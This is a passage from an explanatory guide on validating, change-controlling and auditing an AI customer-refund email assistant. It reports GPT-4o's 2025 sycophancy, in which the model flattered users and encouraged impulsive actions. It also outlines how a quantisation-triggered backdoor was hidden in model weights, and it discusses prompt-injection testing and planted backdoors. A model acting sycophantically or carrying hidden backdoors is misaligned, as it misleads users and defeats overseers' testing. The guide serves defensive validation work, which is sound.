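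The result of a safety test also depends on whether testers count prompts or responses. Kaur cites a report on Anthropic's Claude 2, in which the company sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and counted four prompts with a harmful response. Readers cannot calculate the share of harmful responses from this count, and that share matters because users receive responses. Sampling only one response per prompt can give an unrepresentative result. For one small model, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single run disagreed with the majority of 20 runs on about 7.5% of prompts, and it recommends at least three runs. A majority is the wrong standard for payments, however, because one wrongful payment in 20 runs is already a loss.

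The test emails must also resemble real ones. Suppose damage claims make up 10% of the test set but 40% of the company's mail, and the model misreads 8% of damage claims and 1% of other emails. The error rate would be 1.7% in the test but 3.8% in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) corrects for this by weighting each class of test by how often the team expects it in use, though weighting cannot account for kinds of email that are missing from the test set.

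### Failures that nobody has seen yet

A team can fix each failure it finds, but it also needs to know how likely the next email is to reveal a new kind of failure. The Good-Turing method estimates this probability by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 2,000 test emails reveal 12 kinds of failure, six of which appear only once, the chance that the next email reveals a new kind is about 0.3%.

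A team cannot use this estimate to decide when it may safely stop testing, especially if it checks after every test and stops as soon as the number looks good. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure that remains valid however often the team checks. The paper describes the method as a game in which a gambler bets that this chance has fallen below, say, 10%. The gambler loses money on each test that reveals a new kind of failure and wins a little on each test that does not. For 95% confidence, the team may stop once the gambler has 20 times the original stake, because a gambler would rarely get that far while the true chance was still above 10%.

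The method can need a lot of data. Li and colleagues tried it on records of coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 kinds. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show that fewer than 10% of further sessions would contain a new kind of failure. If an imperfect automated judge had labelled the sessions and people had checked a sample of its verdicts, only 896 sessions would have needed a reliable label, but the total would have risen to 8,943. The refund assistant should need fewer tests because its model can give only 30 valid answers. However, the guarantee covers ordinary use, and an attacker will look for kinds of failure that ordinary customers never cause.

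### An attacker gets more than one try

A failure rate below 1% may be acceptable for lost emails, but not for attacks, as the threat model's example of 1,000 injected emails showed. At 1% per independent attempt, an attacker needs only 100 attempts for the same chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To keep that chance below 5%, the company would need a success rate below about 0.05% per attempt. To show this with 95% confidence, it would need about 5,840 clean tests. If an attacker made 1,000 attempts, it would need about 58,400.

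Attempts may not all have the same chance of success. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each harmful request its own success rate and estimates how these rates vary from a few attempts at each request. If half of all requests succeed 2% of the time and the rest never do, the average is still 1%, but 100 attempts at one randomly chosen request have only a 43% chance of succeeding at least once. Switching to a new request each time brings that chance back to 63%, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better.

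Researchers also count successful attacks differently. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts the usual rule, which counts an attack as successful if any of *N* attempts succeeds, with a stricter rule that requires all of them to succeed. The stricter rule identifies reliable attacks, but release decisions involving payments should use the usual rule because a thief can ignore failed attempts.

An adaptive test that finds no failures is harder to interpret, because each attempt depends on the ones before it. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains. The refund company's 100,000 automated attempts count as one unsuccessful campaign, and entering 100,000 into the formula for random tests would produce far too much confidence.

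The value of that one result depends on how often similar campaigns beat weak and strong systems. If they beat 90% of weak systems and 10% of acceptably strong ones, one unsuccessful campaign multiplies the odds that the system is strong by nine. If they beat 85% of the strong ones too, it multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The company can get some idea of how often the campaign beats weak systems by running it against the original assistant, which could pay refunds. If the testers cannot steal money from that assistant, their failure against the new design is weak evidence that the design is secure.

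For payments, the company should rely more on the design than on any measured rate. The 30-answer script and the daily limit support the design. A single repeatable theft in testing should block the release, no matter how many other tests were clean.

### The decision on release 2026-12

The validator receives these results on 9 December. The ordinary emails in the fourth to sixth rows are random samples from November's mail.

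| Criterion fixed on 20 November | Result | Met |
|---|---|---|
| None of the model's 30 valid answers moves money | No payment | Yes |
| A 5,000-euro adaptive test produces no unsupported payment and reveals no other customer's details | No success within the budget | Yes |
| The backdoor scan finds no unexplained trigger phrase, and finds at least five of six planted backdoors | No phrase; five of six | Yes |
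| No more than two of 628 refund requests get lost | One lost | Yes |
| At least 95% of 2,000 emails get the right link | 1,913, or 95.7% | Yes |
| At least 90% in each language get the right link | English 1,785 of 1,840, or 97%; Polish 128 of 160, or 80% | No |

The validator first questions the results that look good. One lost request in 628 is within the limit, but the validator asks why and learns that the email had an empty subject line. The developer fixes the mail program, which is not part of the model bundle, and the tester sends 50 more emails without subjects. The backdoor scan missed one planted backdoor, and the 1,200 undated tickets are in the training data only under a waiver. The validator accepts both risks because a hidden trigger could at worst cause a customer to get an unhelpful link.

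The Polish result is a clear failure. Refusing the release would be reasonable, but the harm is small and reversible, and the company can keep the affected emails away from the model. The validator writes:

> Release 2026-12, manifest hash beginning c85e, may enter service on 14 December 2026 to choose an order and a reason code for customer emails in English. It failed the language criterion, so the service shall send every email in Polish, or in a language it cannot identify, to staff before the model reads it. This condition ends when a later release gets at least 90% of Polish emails right. The adaptive test is evidence of resistance only to attacks costing up to 5,000 euros. Nobody has examined the base model's training data. This approval does not cover attachments, other languages or any power to make payments. The approval and the waiver for undated tickets both end on 31 January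 2027.

The condition needs a test like any other requirement. Before 14 December, a tester sends 60 Polish emails, and all 60 must reach the staff queue. If they do, the company can be 95% confident that the language filter misses fewer than 5% of Polish emails, which is enough when a missed email results only in a wrong link. If the company receives 150 emails a day, about 12 will be in Polish. At five minutes each, they will take staff an hour a day, which gives the company a reason to fix the model.

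If the model had failed the first criterion, a condition such as closer monitoring would not have been enough, because the money could be gone before anyone read the alert.

### Release before validation is complete

Waiting is sometimes risky too, and the Federal Reserve accepts that an urgent business need may justify using a model before validation is finished. The bank should then give more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected about them, and restrict or closely monitor the model's use. National Law Review lists measures from the OCC's framework that would suit the period before validation is complete, including rate limits, restricted permissions and a way to suspend the system.

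Regulators have not settled how much freedom to allow. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC has asked how its examiners can distinguish controlled experimentation from unsafe adoption. In October, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that US examiners were already asking banks what limits they place on AI agents and how they can shut the agents down. An examiner could at least check whether a pilot has a written limit on losses, an end date and someone able to stop it.

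Suppose that on 7 December the refund company finds a backdoor in the model now in service and switches it off. Staff must answer all 150 emails a day by hand, which takes 12 and a half hours. Release 2026-12 has passed the 30-answer test, but the adaptive test needs two more days. The validator could allow limited use on these terms:

- The tests for payments and for other customers' details on the fixed list of injection emails are complete. Nobody may postpone these.
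- The model handles no more than 30 English emails a day.
- An employee reads each email and the proposed reply before sending it, and may change or reject the reply. The OCC warns that merely clicking a button is not meaningful oversight, so the employee needs enough time to read both.
- Support staff know which tests are unfinished and can switch the model off without asking a developer.
- The permission expires at midnight on 9 December, and the deployment service enforces it.

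This would save staff at most two and a half hours a day, less the time they spend checking replies. The company may reasonably decide that the saving is too small and pay for two days of overtime instead. If it uses the model early and the adaptive test is late, all emails go back to staff at midnight on 9 December unless the validator signs an extension.

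## Change control: which changes reopen validation

The approval of release 2026-12 covers one exact version of the refund assistant, and the company will want to change that version within weeks. Change control is the team's procedure for recording, classifying, testing, approving and releasing a proposed change, and for reversing it if necessary. The difficult part is deciding how much of the validation to repeat. Repeating all of it after every edit would make small repairs so slow that people put them off, but if the team repeated none of it, customers would be using a model that nobody has validated.

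### What counts as a change

The deployment service already checks the signature and hashes of the six files in the model bundle. The assistant's behaviour also depends on things outside the bundle, so the company needs to track changes to more than those six files.

| What changes | Example for the refund assistant | Does a hash in the manifest change? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The monthly fine-tuning | Yes |
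| Training data | Tickets from a new chat service | Yes, once the developer retrains |
| System prompt | A new line explaining a reason code | Yes |
| Tools and permissions | A higher daily refund limit | No |
| Numerical precision | Weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 | Only if the stored file changes; the server can also convert the weights on loading |
| Decoding settings, which control how the program picks each word from the model's probabilities | A higher temperature, which makes answers more random | Only if the server takes them from the bundle |
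| Libraries | A new version of the program that runs the model | No |
| Serving hardware | A different make of processor | No |
| A supplier's silent update | The mail provider starts shortening long emails | No |

The company can close part of this gap by adding the library versions, processor type, precision and decoding settings to the release record. At startup, the service compares the record with the server it is running on. To test this check, a tester raises the decoding temperature on a copy of the server, and the service must not start.

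Silent updates are harder to control. The refund company runs its own copy of the base model, so the publisher cannot change it remotely. A company that rents a model over the internet should ask for a fixed, dated version. ETSI recommends that developers provide versioned interfaces and early access to new models so operators can evaluate a change before it takes effect. A supplier can still change the servers without changing the version number, so the company should also send the model the same 50 test emails every morning and investigate if the answers change.

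### Small changes with large effects

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports how two chat models responded to harmful requests before and after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for a small Llama 2 model. Both models are now old, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest. But a company that fine-tunes every month still has to measure this effect each time, because inspecting the training data won't reveal it.

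Quantisation saves memory by storing weights at lower precision, which rounds each one slightly. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira, Vero and colleagues used this rounding to hide an attack. They trained a model to misbehave and worked out how far each weight could move without changing its rounded value. They then retrained the model within those limits until the full-precision version behaved well. Anyone who tested the published model would find nothing wrong, but the bad behaviour would return when a user quantised it. A follow-up, *Mind the Gap* (2025), extended the attack to the GGUF format. In one scenario, the rate of insecure code differed by up to 88.7 percentage points between the full-precision and quantised models. Testers therefore need to test a model at the precision it will run at. This matters for the refund company because its base model came from outside.

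Adding a single sentence to a system prompt can also make a model perform worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes an instruction that limited its coding agent to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 words in a final answer. Anthropic had found no problems in several weeks of internal tests. After complaints, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. It withdrew the instruction four days after release and now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to that prompt.

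### The procedure

Suppose a developer wants to add a line to the refund assistant's system prompt to explain that "it never turned up" means a lost parcel. The change goes through seven steps.

1. Request. The developer writes down what will change, why, which requirements it could affect and how to reverse it.
2. Classify. A tester puts the change in one of three classes, according to what it could affect rather than how many lines it alters.
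3. Test. The testers run the tests for that class on the complete release, at the precision and on the hardware that production uses.
4. Approve. A named person compares the results with pass marks fixed beforehand. The pipeline blocks any change that lacks this person's approval.
5. Release in stages. For a week, the new version reads every English email alongside the old one, but the service sends only the old version's answers. The new version then handles a tenth of the emails for two days, and after that all of them.
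6. Watch. Staff track complaints and wrong links for two more weeks. A single log shows when every change began, including changes to servers and routing.
7. Roll back. The previous release stays on the server, and the employee on call can restore it within 15 minutes without asking a developer.

Running the two versions side by side matters because the company receives only about 138 English emails a day. A tenth of those is about 14, and a fault that affects one email in a hundred has a 13% chance of appearing among them. A week of parallel running gives about 970 pairs of answers, and staff need to read only the emails on which the versions disagree.

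A rollback has to restore the weights, prompt and settings together, because the old weights may work badly with the new prompt. The old release's approval must still be valid. The developer also has to keep answers from the faulty period out of the next training dataset. ETSI requires a tested recovery plan but only recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state. Booth and colleagues suggest being prepared to stop using a model at any time and carry on by other means. For the refund company, that means having enough staff to answer the emails.

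A monthly drill would show whether the 15-minute target is realistic. The tester announces a fault at an unexpected time, and the employee on call has to restore the previous release and confirm its manifest hash.

### Three changes that went wrong

OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have each had to explain a faulty change to a live model. The OpenAI and Anthropic cases were quality failures, not attacks. The xAI case was a security failure because an employee bypassed a control, though xAI reported no outside attacker.

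On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company tests many small training changes separately and then combines them. The changes in this update concerned user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial alone. Together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One change rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

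The test step failed because OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk. The approval step failed too. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because its evaluations and a small user trial looked good. The later steps worked better. OpenAI saw the problem within two days, changed the system prompt that Sunday night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It now says it will block a release over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good. The refund company could require its approver to answer every tester's doubt in writing, or to order a test that would settle it.

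Three weeks later, Grok, xAI's chatbot, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and video games. Newsday (2025) reports that an employee had changed its instructions at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but the employee bypassed it, which was possible because the system did not enforce it. In February, another change to Grok's instructions had gone live without anyone confirming it.

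xAI promised to publish its prompts and add checks so that employees could not change them without review. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, it also planned a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders find a bad change after release, but only the checks can prevent one. The refund company already tests whether its pipeline rejects an unapproved prompt. The tester should also try to edit the prompt directly on the production server, since someone avoiding review would not use the pipeline.

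Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. None of them involved new weights, so a signature check on the model would have passed throughout.

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4, until a routine load-balancing change on 29 August made it worse. In the worst hour, the share reached 16%.
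- On 25 August, a wrong server setting began to put stray Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers.
- In the same week, new code for choosing words exposed a compiler bug. It sometimes made the program discard the most likely next word.

An earlier repair had hidden the compiler bug. Parts of the system calculated probabilities at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, so they could produce different results for which word was most likely. Anthropic added a workaround for this in December 2024. In August it corrected the precision and removed the workaround, exposing the compiler bug. A team that removes an old repair should therefore treat the removal as a separate change.

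The test and watch steps both failed. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Users had complained since early August, but the company had no clear way to connect their reports to particular changes. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run quality checks continuously on production systems.

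Routine test requests can reveal such a fault only if there are enough of them. If 0.8% of new conversations go to the wrong server, 20 test conversations have a 15% chance of including one. If 16% do, the chance is 97%. Even when a test conversation reaches the wrong server, someone has to notice that the answer is worse than usual.

### What NIST and ETSI ask for

NIST's two triggers for retesting, a retrained model and a new data source, are clear but narrow. A rewritten prompt or a new processor would meet neither, so xAI and Anthropic could have made their changes without triggering a retest. Booth and colleagues also suggest automating regression tests, which check whether a change broke something that worked before.

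ETSI's provision 5.4.1-2 is wider but vaguer. Developers "should" treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again, but the provision does not define "major". Each company has to define it, preferably before it has a particular update to release. ETSI is firmer about communication, because operators "shall" tell users before updating a model. The refund company could do this with a dated notice on its support page.

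### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The AI Act attaches legal consequences to a substantial modification of a high-risk system, and to a change of purpose that makes any other system high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a substantial modification as a change made after a system has gone on the market or into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. This assessment is the process of showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The modified system then needs a new conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

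Many ordinary updates are hard to classify. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a retailer with a tool for screening applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses the tool to judge employees for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings, the change is probably substantial. It is less clear whether a change is substantial if the retailer retrains the tool on the latest year's applications, lowers the score needed for the shortlist or replaces the underlying language model with a newer version.

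Whether a change reopens validation depends heavily on what the first assessment covered. Schnurr points out that this gives providers a strategic choice. A broad assessment requires more work at the start but leaves room for later changes. The Act also has a specific rule for systems that continue to learn in service, under which changes that the provider determined and documented in advance are not substantial. It is doubtful whether a model that developers retrain monthly "continues to learn" in this sense. But the provider may not need that rule, because the general definition already excludes planned changes.

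A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The same happens if it puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, for example by building a chatbot-based tool to rank job applicants. When a change requires a new assessment, manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect, according to the Commission's general guide to product rules, which Schnurr cites.

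It can be hard to tell what a change leaves unaffected when systems are connected. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital system estimates each patient's risk before an operation, and a separate system uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm afterwards. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients but also shifts its estimates, so the alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed the alarm system. A change request should therefore list every program that uses the model's output.

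The Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026. Schnurr suggests learning from the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, which defines the term similarly. The questions in that draft are whether a software update introduces new routes for attack, makes new attack scenarios possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. They are useful for any team, including one whose system is not high-risk.

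### Three classes for the refund assistant

The refund company defines its classes by what a change could affect.

| Class | Changes | Tests | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: cannot affect what the model reads, what it answers or what the system may do | Correcting a spelling mistake in a fixed reply; adding a chart to the monitoring page | Automated requirement tests; the script that tries all 30 valid answers | A second developer |
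| Moderate: may affect which of the 30 answers the model gives | Monthly retraining under an approved plan; prompt wording; decoding settings; libraries; serving hardware | The minor tests; 300 injection emails; the lost-request test; a comparison of old and new versions on 1,000 emails; for retraining, the data checks and backdoor scan too | The validator |
| Major: may affect what the system can do or who can attack it, or may make earlier evidence invalid | A new base model, precision, data source, reason code, language, tool or permission; a higher refund limit | A revised threat model and full validation, including the 5,000-euro adaptive test | The validator and the head of finance |

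A change to the model's numerical precision is major because the backdoor scan covered the model only at its old precision. Anyone may move a change to a higher class, but only the validator may move it to a lower one. A change that fits no class counts as major until the validator decides otherwise.

When several changes are released together, the release takes the highest class among them, and the testers test the changes in combination. OpenAI's update is a good reason for this rule. A company could also treat every fifth moderate change since the last full validation as major, because small changes can add up.

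### An emergency route

Emergencies need a faster procedure, but only for actions that clearly reduce risk. Without advance approval, the employee on call may switch off the model, restore the previous approved release, lower the refund limit or route all emails to staff. The employee records the reason within an hour.

Any other urgent change needs two people, one of whom did not write it. Even an emergency prompt edit, like the one OpenAI made before its rollback, could cause new problems. The testers first run the 30-answer script and 30 injection emails. The pipeline then lets the change through for 72 hours. If the change has not passed the full tests for its class by then, the service returns to the last approved release.

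The company should count how often developers use the emergency route. If they use it every month, the normal procedure is probably too slow, or someone is avoiding it.

### A plan agreed in advance

Medical regulation offers a way to approve a series of similar changes at once. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI-enabled medical device submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without a new application for each one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides a plan into three parts:

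- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the maker can test.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and explains how the protocol limits the risks.

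A plan is optional and covers only the changes it describes. In one FDA example, an imaging system highlights possible cancers, and its plan allows retraining to make it faster as long as its accuracy stays above set levels. The maker retrains it, and processing becomes 20% faster with statistically equivalent accuracy, so no new application is necessary. The maker then wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug. This change is not in the plan and could significantly affect safety, so the maker has to apply again. A planned change also falls outside the plan if it misses its performance target or if the maker uses a different method to carry it out.

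The refund company can apply this idea to its monthly retraining, with the validator taking the regulator's role. The validator's approval of release 2026-12 ends on 31 January 2027 anyway, so the company trains the January release without the 1,200 undated tickets, validates it in full and uses it as the reference for later versions.

| Part | Retraining plan, version 1, for the releases of February to June 2027 |
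|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Once a month, the developer fine-tunes the same version of the base model on a new snapshot of tickets from the support mailbox. The model may get better at choosing among the customer's orders and the six reason codes. Nothing else changes. |
| Protocol: data management | Every ticket has a source and date. No customer account contributes more than five. Staff assign the labels without seeing the assistant's answers. |
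| Protocol: retraining | Each run starts from the original base model, with January's code and settings. The developer reports every run, including failed ones. |
| Protocol: performance evaluation | The release passes all the moderate tests. At least 95% of emails overall, and 90% in each approved language, get the right link. It is not significantly worse than last month's release or January's on the same 1,000 emails. |
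| Protocol: update procedures | The new version runs beside the old one for a week. The company posts a notice for customers before the switch and keeps the old release ready. |
| Impact assessment | Benefit: the model learns about new products and wording. Risks: planted tickets, mistakes on emails it used to get right and slow decline over several months. The data checks, backdoor scan and two comparisons reduce these risks. A bad answer can at worst send an unhelpful link. |

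If the March release fails a test, the developer cannot release it under the plan, and nobody may lower the pass mark so that it passes. The validator must approve any change to the plan, and the new version applies only to later releases.

### Comparing two versions on the same emails

A regression test should compare the old and new versions on the same cases. Suppose the testers collect 1,000 difficult emails. The old version gets 900 right and the new one 880, so accuracy falls by only two percentage points. The table gives more detail.

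| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 850 | 50 |
| Old version wrong | 30 | 70 |

The new version fixes 30 emails and breaks 50. McNemar's test uses only these 80, because the other 920 do not help to distinguish the versions. If neither version were better, each of the 80 would be equally likely to go either way, and the split should be close to 40 each. The test measures how far the real split is from that:

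(50 − 30)² / (50 + 30) = 400 / 80 = 5.0

If the two versions were equally good, a statistic this large would occur about 2.5% of the time (p ≈ 0.025), so the drop is probably real. If the testers had treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of emails, they would have found p ≈ 0.15 and might have dismissed the drop as noise.

The statistic does not measure how serious the broken emails are, so a tester should read all 50. They might all concern furniture, or the new version might be confusing lost parcels with late ones. A version that fixed 50 emails and broke 50 others would score zero on the test despite the 50 new failures. McNemar's test is also unsuitable for the most serious failures, such as theft, where one repeatable case is enough to block the release.

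Random variation in a model's answers can make two versions look more different than they are. The tester can measure this variation by running the old version twice. If many answers change between the runs, the tester should run each version five times on every email and compare the majority answers.

### Twelve gates a year

The company runs this comparison every month. Suppose it investigates whenever p is below 0.05, in either direction, because a sudden improvement could mean that test emails have leaked into the training data. Each month, a new version that is no better or worse has a 5% chance of causing a false alarm. Over twelve independent months, the chance of at least one is

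1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

A team that does not expect this may decide after one false alarm that the test is unreliable and start ignoring it. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss real faults. To keep the yearly chance of a false alarm near 5%, the company would need a threshold of about 0.4% each month. The version that broke 50 emails and fixed 30 would then pass.

It is better to respond to an alarm with a larger test. The testers compare the versions on 3,000 new emails and hold the release if the second result is also significant and in the same direction. If the new version breaks 50 emails and fixes 30 in every thousand, the second test has about a 97% chance of confirming the alarm. If each new version were as good as the old one, the testers would hold a release by mistake about once in 800 months. The versions disagree on about 240 emails in the larger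 test, which a tester can read in four hours at a minute each.

With 1,000 emails, the monthly test would still miss a decline of this size about 39% of the time. It would nearly always miss a decline of half a point a month, which adds up to six points in a year. The retraining plan therefore also compares each release with January's. Similarly, the FDA says a plan's impact assessment should compare each modified version with the original device. The extra comparison adds some false alarms, but a slow decline would be hard to find without it.

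### Full or tiered revalidation

The best argument for repeating the full validation after every change is that classifying a change requires someone to predict what it could affect before testing it, and that person may want the change released. Anthropic regarded its load-balancing change as routine and OpenAI expected its update to be fairly subtle, but both companies were wrong, although they knew their systems well.

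However, full validation would not necessarily have caught either problem. OpenAI put the update through evaluations, expert testing and a trial with users, but none of these measured sycophancy. Anthropic's standard evaluations also missed its server faults. Running the same tests more often does little good if they do not measure what has gone wrong.

Full validation is also expensive. Suppose the refund company pays 5,000 euros for the adaptive test and 30 euros an hour for 60 hours of staff time, or 6,800 euros in total. Doing this every month would cost 81,600 euros a year. The moderate tests take ten hours of staff time, which costs 300 euros. With four full validations and eight lighter ones, the company would spend 29,600 euros a year. It could use some of the 52,000 euros saved to write new tests, which would probably find more faults than eight more runs of the old ones. Tiering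 also gets security fixes to customers sooner.

Tiered revalidation is better for the refund assistant, mainly because a wrong classification can do only limited harm. The model cannot pay anyone, and the company can restore the old version within minutes. The original assistant, which could send money based on an email, would have needed full validation for any change that might affect its answers. A system whose mistakes are irreversible, or one that changes only once a year, would also need full validation for such changes.

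The company can check its classes by fully validating some changes chosen at random. Two of the four full validations each year take place in January and July. For the other two, the validator picks a moderate change at random after it has passed the lighter tests. If full validation finds a serious fault, the company adds a test for it to the moderate class or moves that kind of change to the major class. If the lighter tests miss a fault in one change out of ten, two random picks a year have only a 19% chance of finding such a fault. A company that makes hundreds of changes a year can pick more of them and will learn sooner whether its classes are right.

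## Auditing the controls and measuring their effect

An audit checks whether a company does what its records describe. It covers everyone's work, including the validator's, so the validator cannot carry it out. The refund company could hire an outside auditor for two days, twice a year.

### Tracing in both directions

The auditor picks one deployed model and traces it back to its data, code, tests and approvals to find anything in service that nobody tested or approved. Then the auditor picks one past change and traces it forward to the live service, which exposes changes that people approved but never made, or made differently.

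1. Choose the samples. The auditor chooses both and names them on the day, so nobody can tidy the files beforehand.
2. Start from the live server. The auditor reads the running model's manifest hash and looks for it in the release records. Starting from the records would show only that they agree with each other.
3. Follow the data. The auditor recomputes the snapshot's hash, then picks 20 tickets at random and finds the original emails. If one ticket in ten had a false source, a sample of 20 would miss the problem 12% of the time.
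4. Follow the code from the build log to the commit and its reviewer.
5. Follow the tests. The auditor recounts the failures in the raw logs and compares dates. The pass marks must be older than the results, and the approval must be older than the deployment.
6. Trace the change from its request through its class, tests and approval, then look for its effect on the live service.
7. Break one control in a test copy and see who notices.
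8. Give each gap an owner and a deadline. The next audit begins with these gaps.

ETSI requires most of the records that this procedure uses, including an inventory of assets and their connections, and logs of what the system and its users do. An auditor should also check three ETSI requirements that a technical team can easily forget. The company must publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, tell customers if it uses their emails for retraining, and securely delete the data and settings of any model it retires.

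| Evidence to ask for | Sign of paper compliance |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments for the last three releases | The text is identical, although the system has changed |
| A year of test results | No test has ever failed |
| All waivers, including expired ones | Someone renews each waiver whenever it runs out |
| Approvals, with times | The approver signs within a minute, or after the release |
| Access lists | Former employees are still on them |
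| Asset inventory | The auditor finds a server that is not listed |
| Recovery plan and drill logs | The plan exists but the logs do not |

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A test with a 10% chance of failing each month has a 28% chance of passing twelve times in a row. If a test has never failed, the auditor should ask someone to break the control it checks and see whether the test fails.

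### The gap in the refund assistant

Suppose that in January 2027 the auditor picks release 2026-12 and December's repair for emails without a subject line. The repair is a good choice because it changed the mail program, which no hash in the model bundle covers. The auditor finds the request, the log of 50 test emails and the approval, then sends the live service an email without a subject, and the assistant answers it.

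The backward trace also goes well until the auditor opens the log of the backdoor scan. The scan counted phrases in all 40,000 tickets, even though it ran in the test environment, which has no access to training data. The firewall had worked, but a developer had given a tester a copy of the snapshot on an encrypted drive at the tester's request. The copy, which contains customers' personal details, is still in the test environment, and an outside tester's account can read it.

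The company had given its testers a job they could not do within its own rules. Nobody was being dishonest, but the company now breaks ETSI's provision 5.2.2-3, which allows training data from non-public sources only in the training and development environments. The company's tests missed the problem because they checked network connections but not files.

The company deletes the copy and asks its lawyer whether data protection law requires anything more. From then on, the phrase count runs in the training environment, and testers receive only the list of phrases. If they need to read the tickets that contain a suspicious phrase, they do so in the training environment under supervision. The company also adds a requirement that the test environment shall contain no customer tickets. To test this requirement, a tester copies in ten invented tickets, which a nightly search must report by morning.

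### Conformance assessment

An auditor who uses ETSI's standard still has to decide what satisfies a phrase such as "proportionate protections". ETSI is preparing a companion specification, TS 104 216, which the standard's introduction describes as guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems against the standard's provisions. The specification is an optional reference, so a company can conform to the standard without it.

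Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that the assessment specification was still in development. In May, ETSI's *A world first* (2026) promoted the standard's implementation guide and its mappings to other countries' guidance, but did not mention a finished assessment specification. A company that wants to claim conformity should check ETSI's current list before hiring an assessor. Without a common method, two assessors could reach different verdicts on the same system. Such a method could include test scenarios and pass/fail criteria, as ETSI's related specification on deepfakes does, according to Biometric Update's *ETSI releases specification to help mitigate AI deepfake risk*.

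ETSI has already published a more general method, TS 104 008, for systems that change too often for periodic audits. According to Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* (2026), a company turns its obligations into measurements with thresholds, and software collects the evidence and updates the system's conformity status. A new cycle starts on a schedule or after an event such as a model update or a drop in performance. The company can assess the results itself or show them to an outside auditor.

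This would suit the refund assistant's monthly retraining, and the nightly access checks already work in a similar way. But continuous measurement covers only what someone has thought to measure. It would not have found the copied tickets, because nobody had written a check for them. The company therefore needs occasional visits from someone who can investigate unexpected findings.

Buyers can also pay for outside assessments, but need to check what these cover. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three schemes that the British Standards Institution (BSI) announced in October 2026. The one for language-model applications can measure correctness, factual consistency, relevance, toxicity and summary quality. A good score would be useful evidence for validation but would not rule out poisoned training data.

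### What practitioners know

There is little recent evidence about practice. Biometric Update cites BSI research in which only a quarter of business leaders had a formal AI governance programme, and 28% knew which data sources their AI models used. BSI sells assessments, so it has an interest in findings like these. The 28% figure may also understate what organisations know, since a leader who does not know the sources may employ a developer who does.

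*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 12 professionals in security or machine learning. Concern about attacks on models was significantly associated with security education (p = 0.017) and security work experience (p = 0.035), but not with machine learning education (p = 0.101) or experience (p = 0.056). The sample is small, and with six such comparisons, neither security result would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The researchers also recruited partly at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity, so the sample is neither representative nor very recent.

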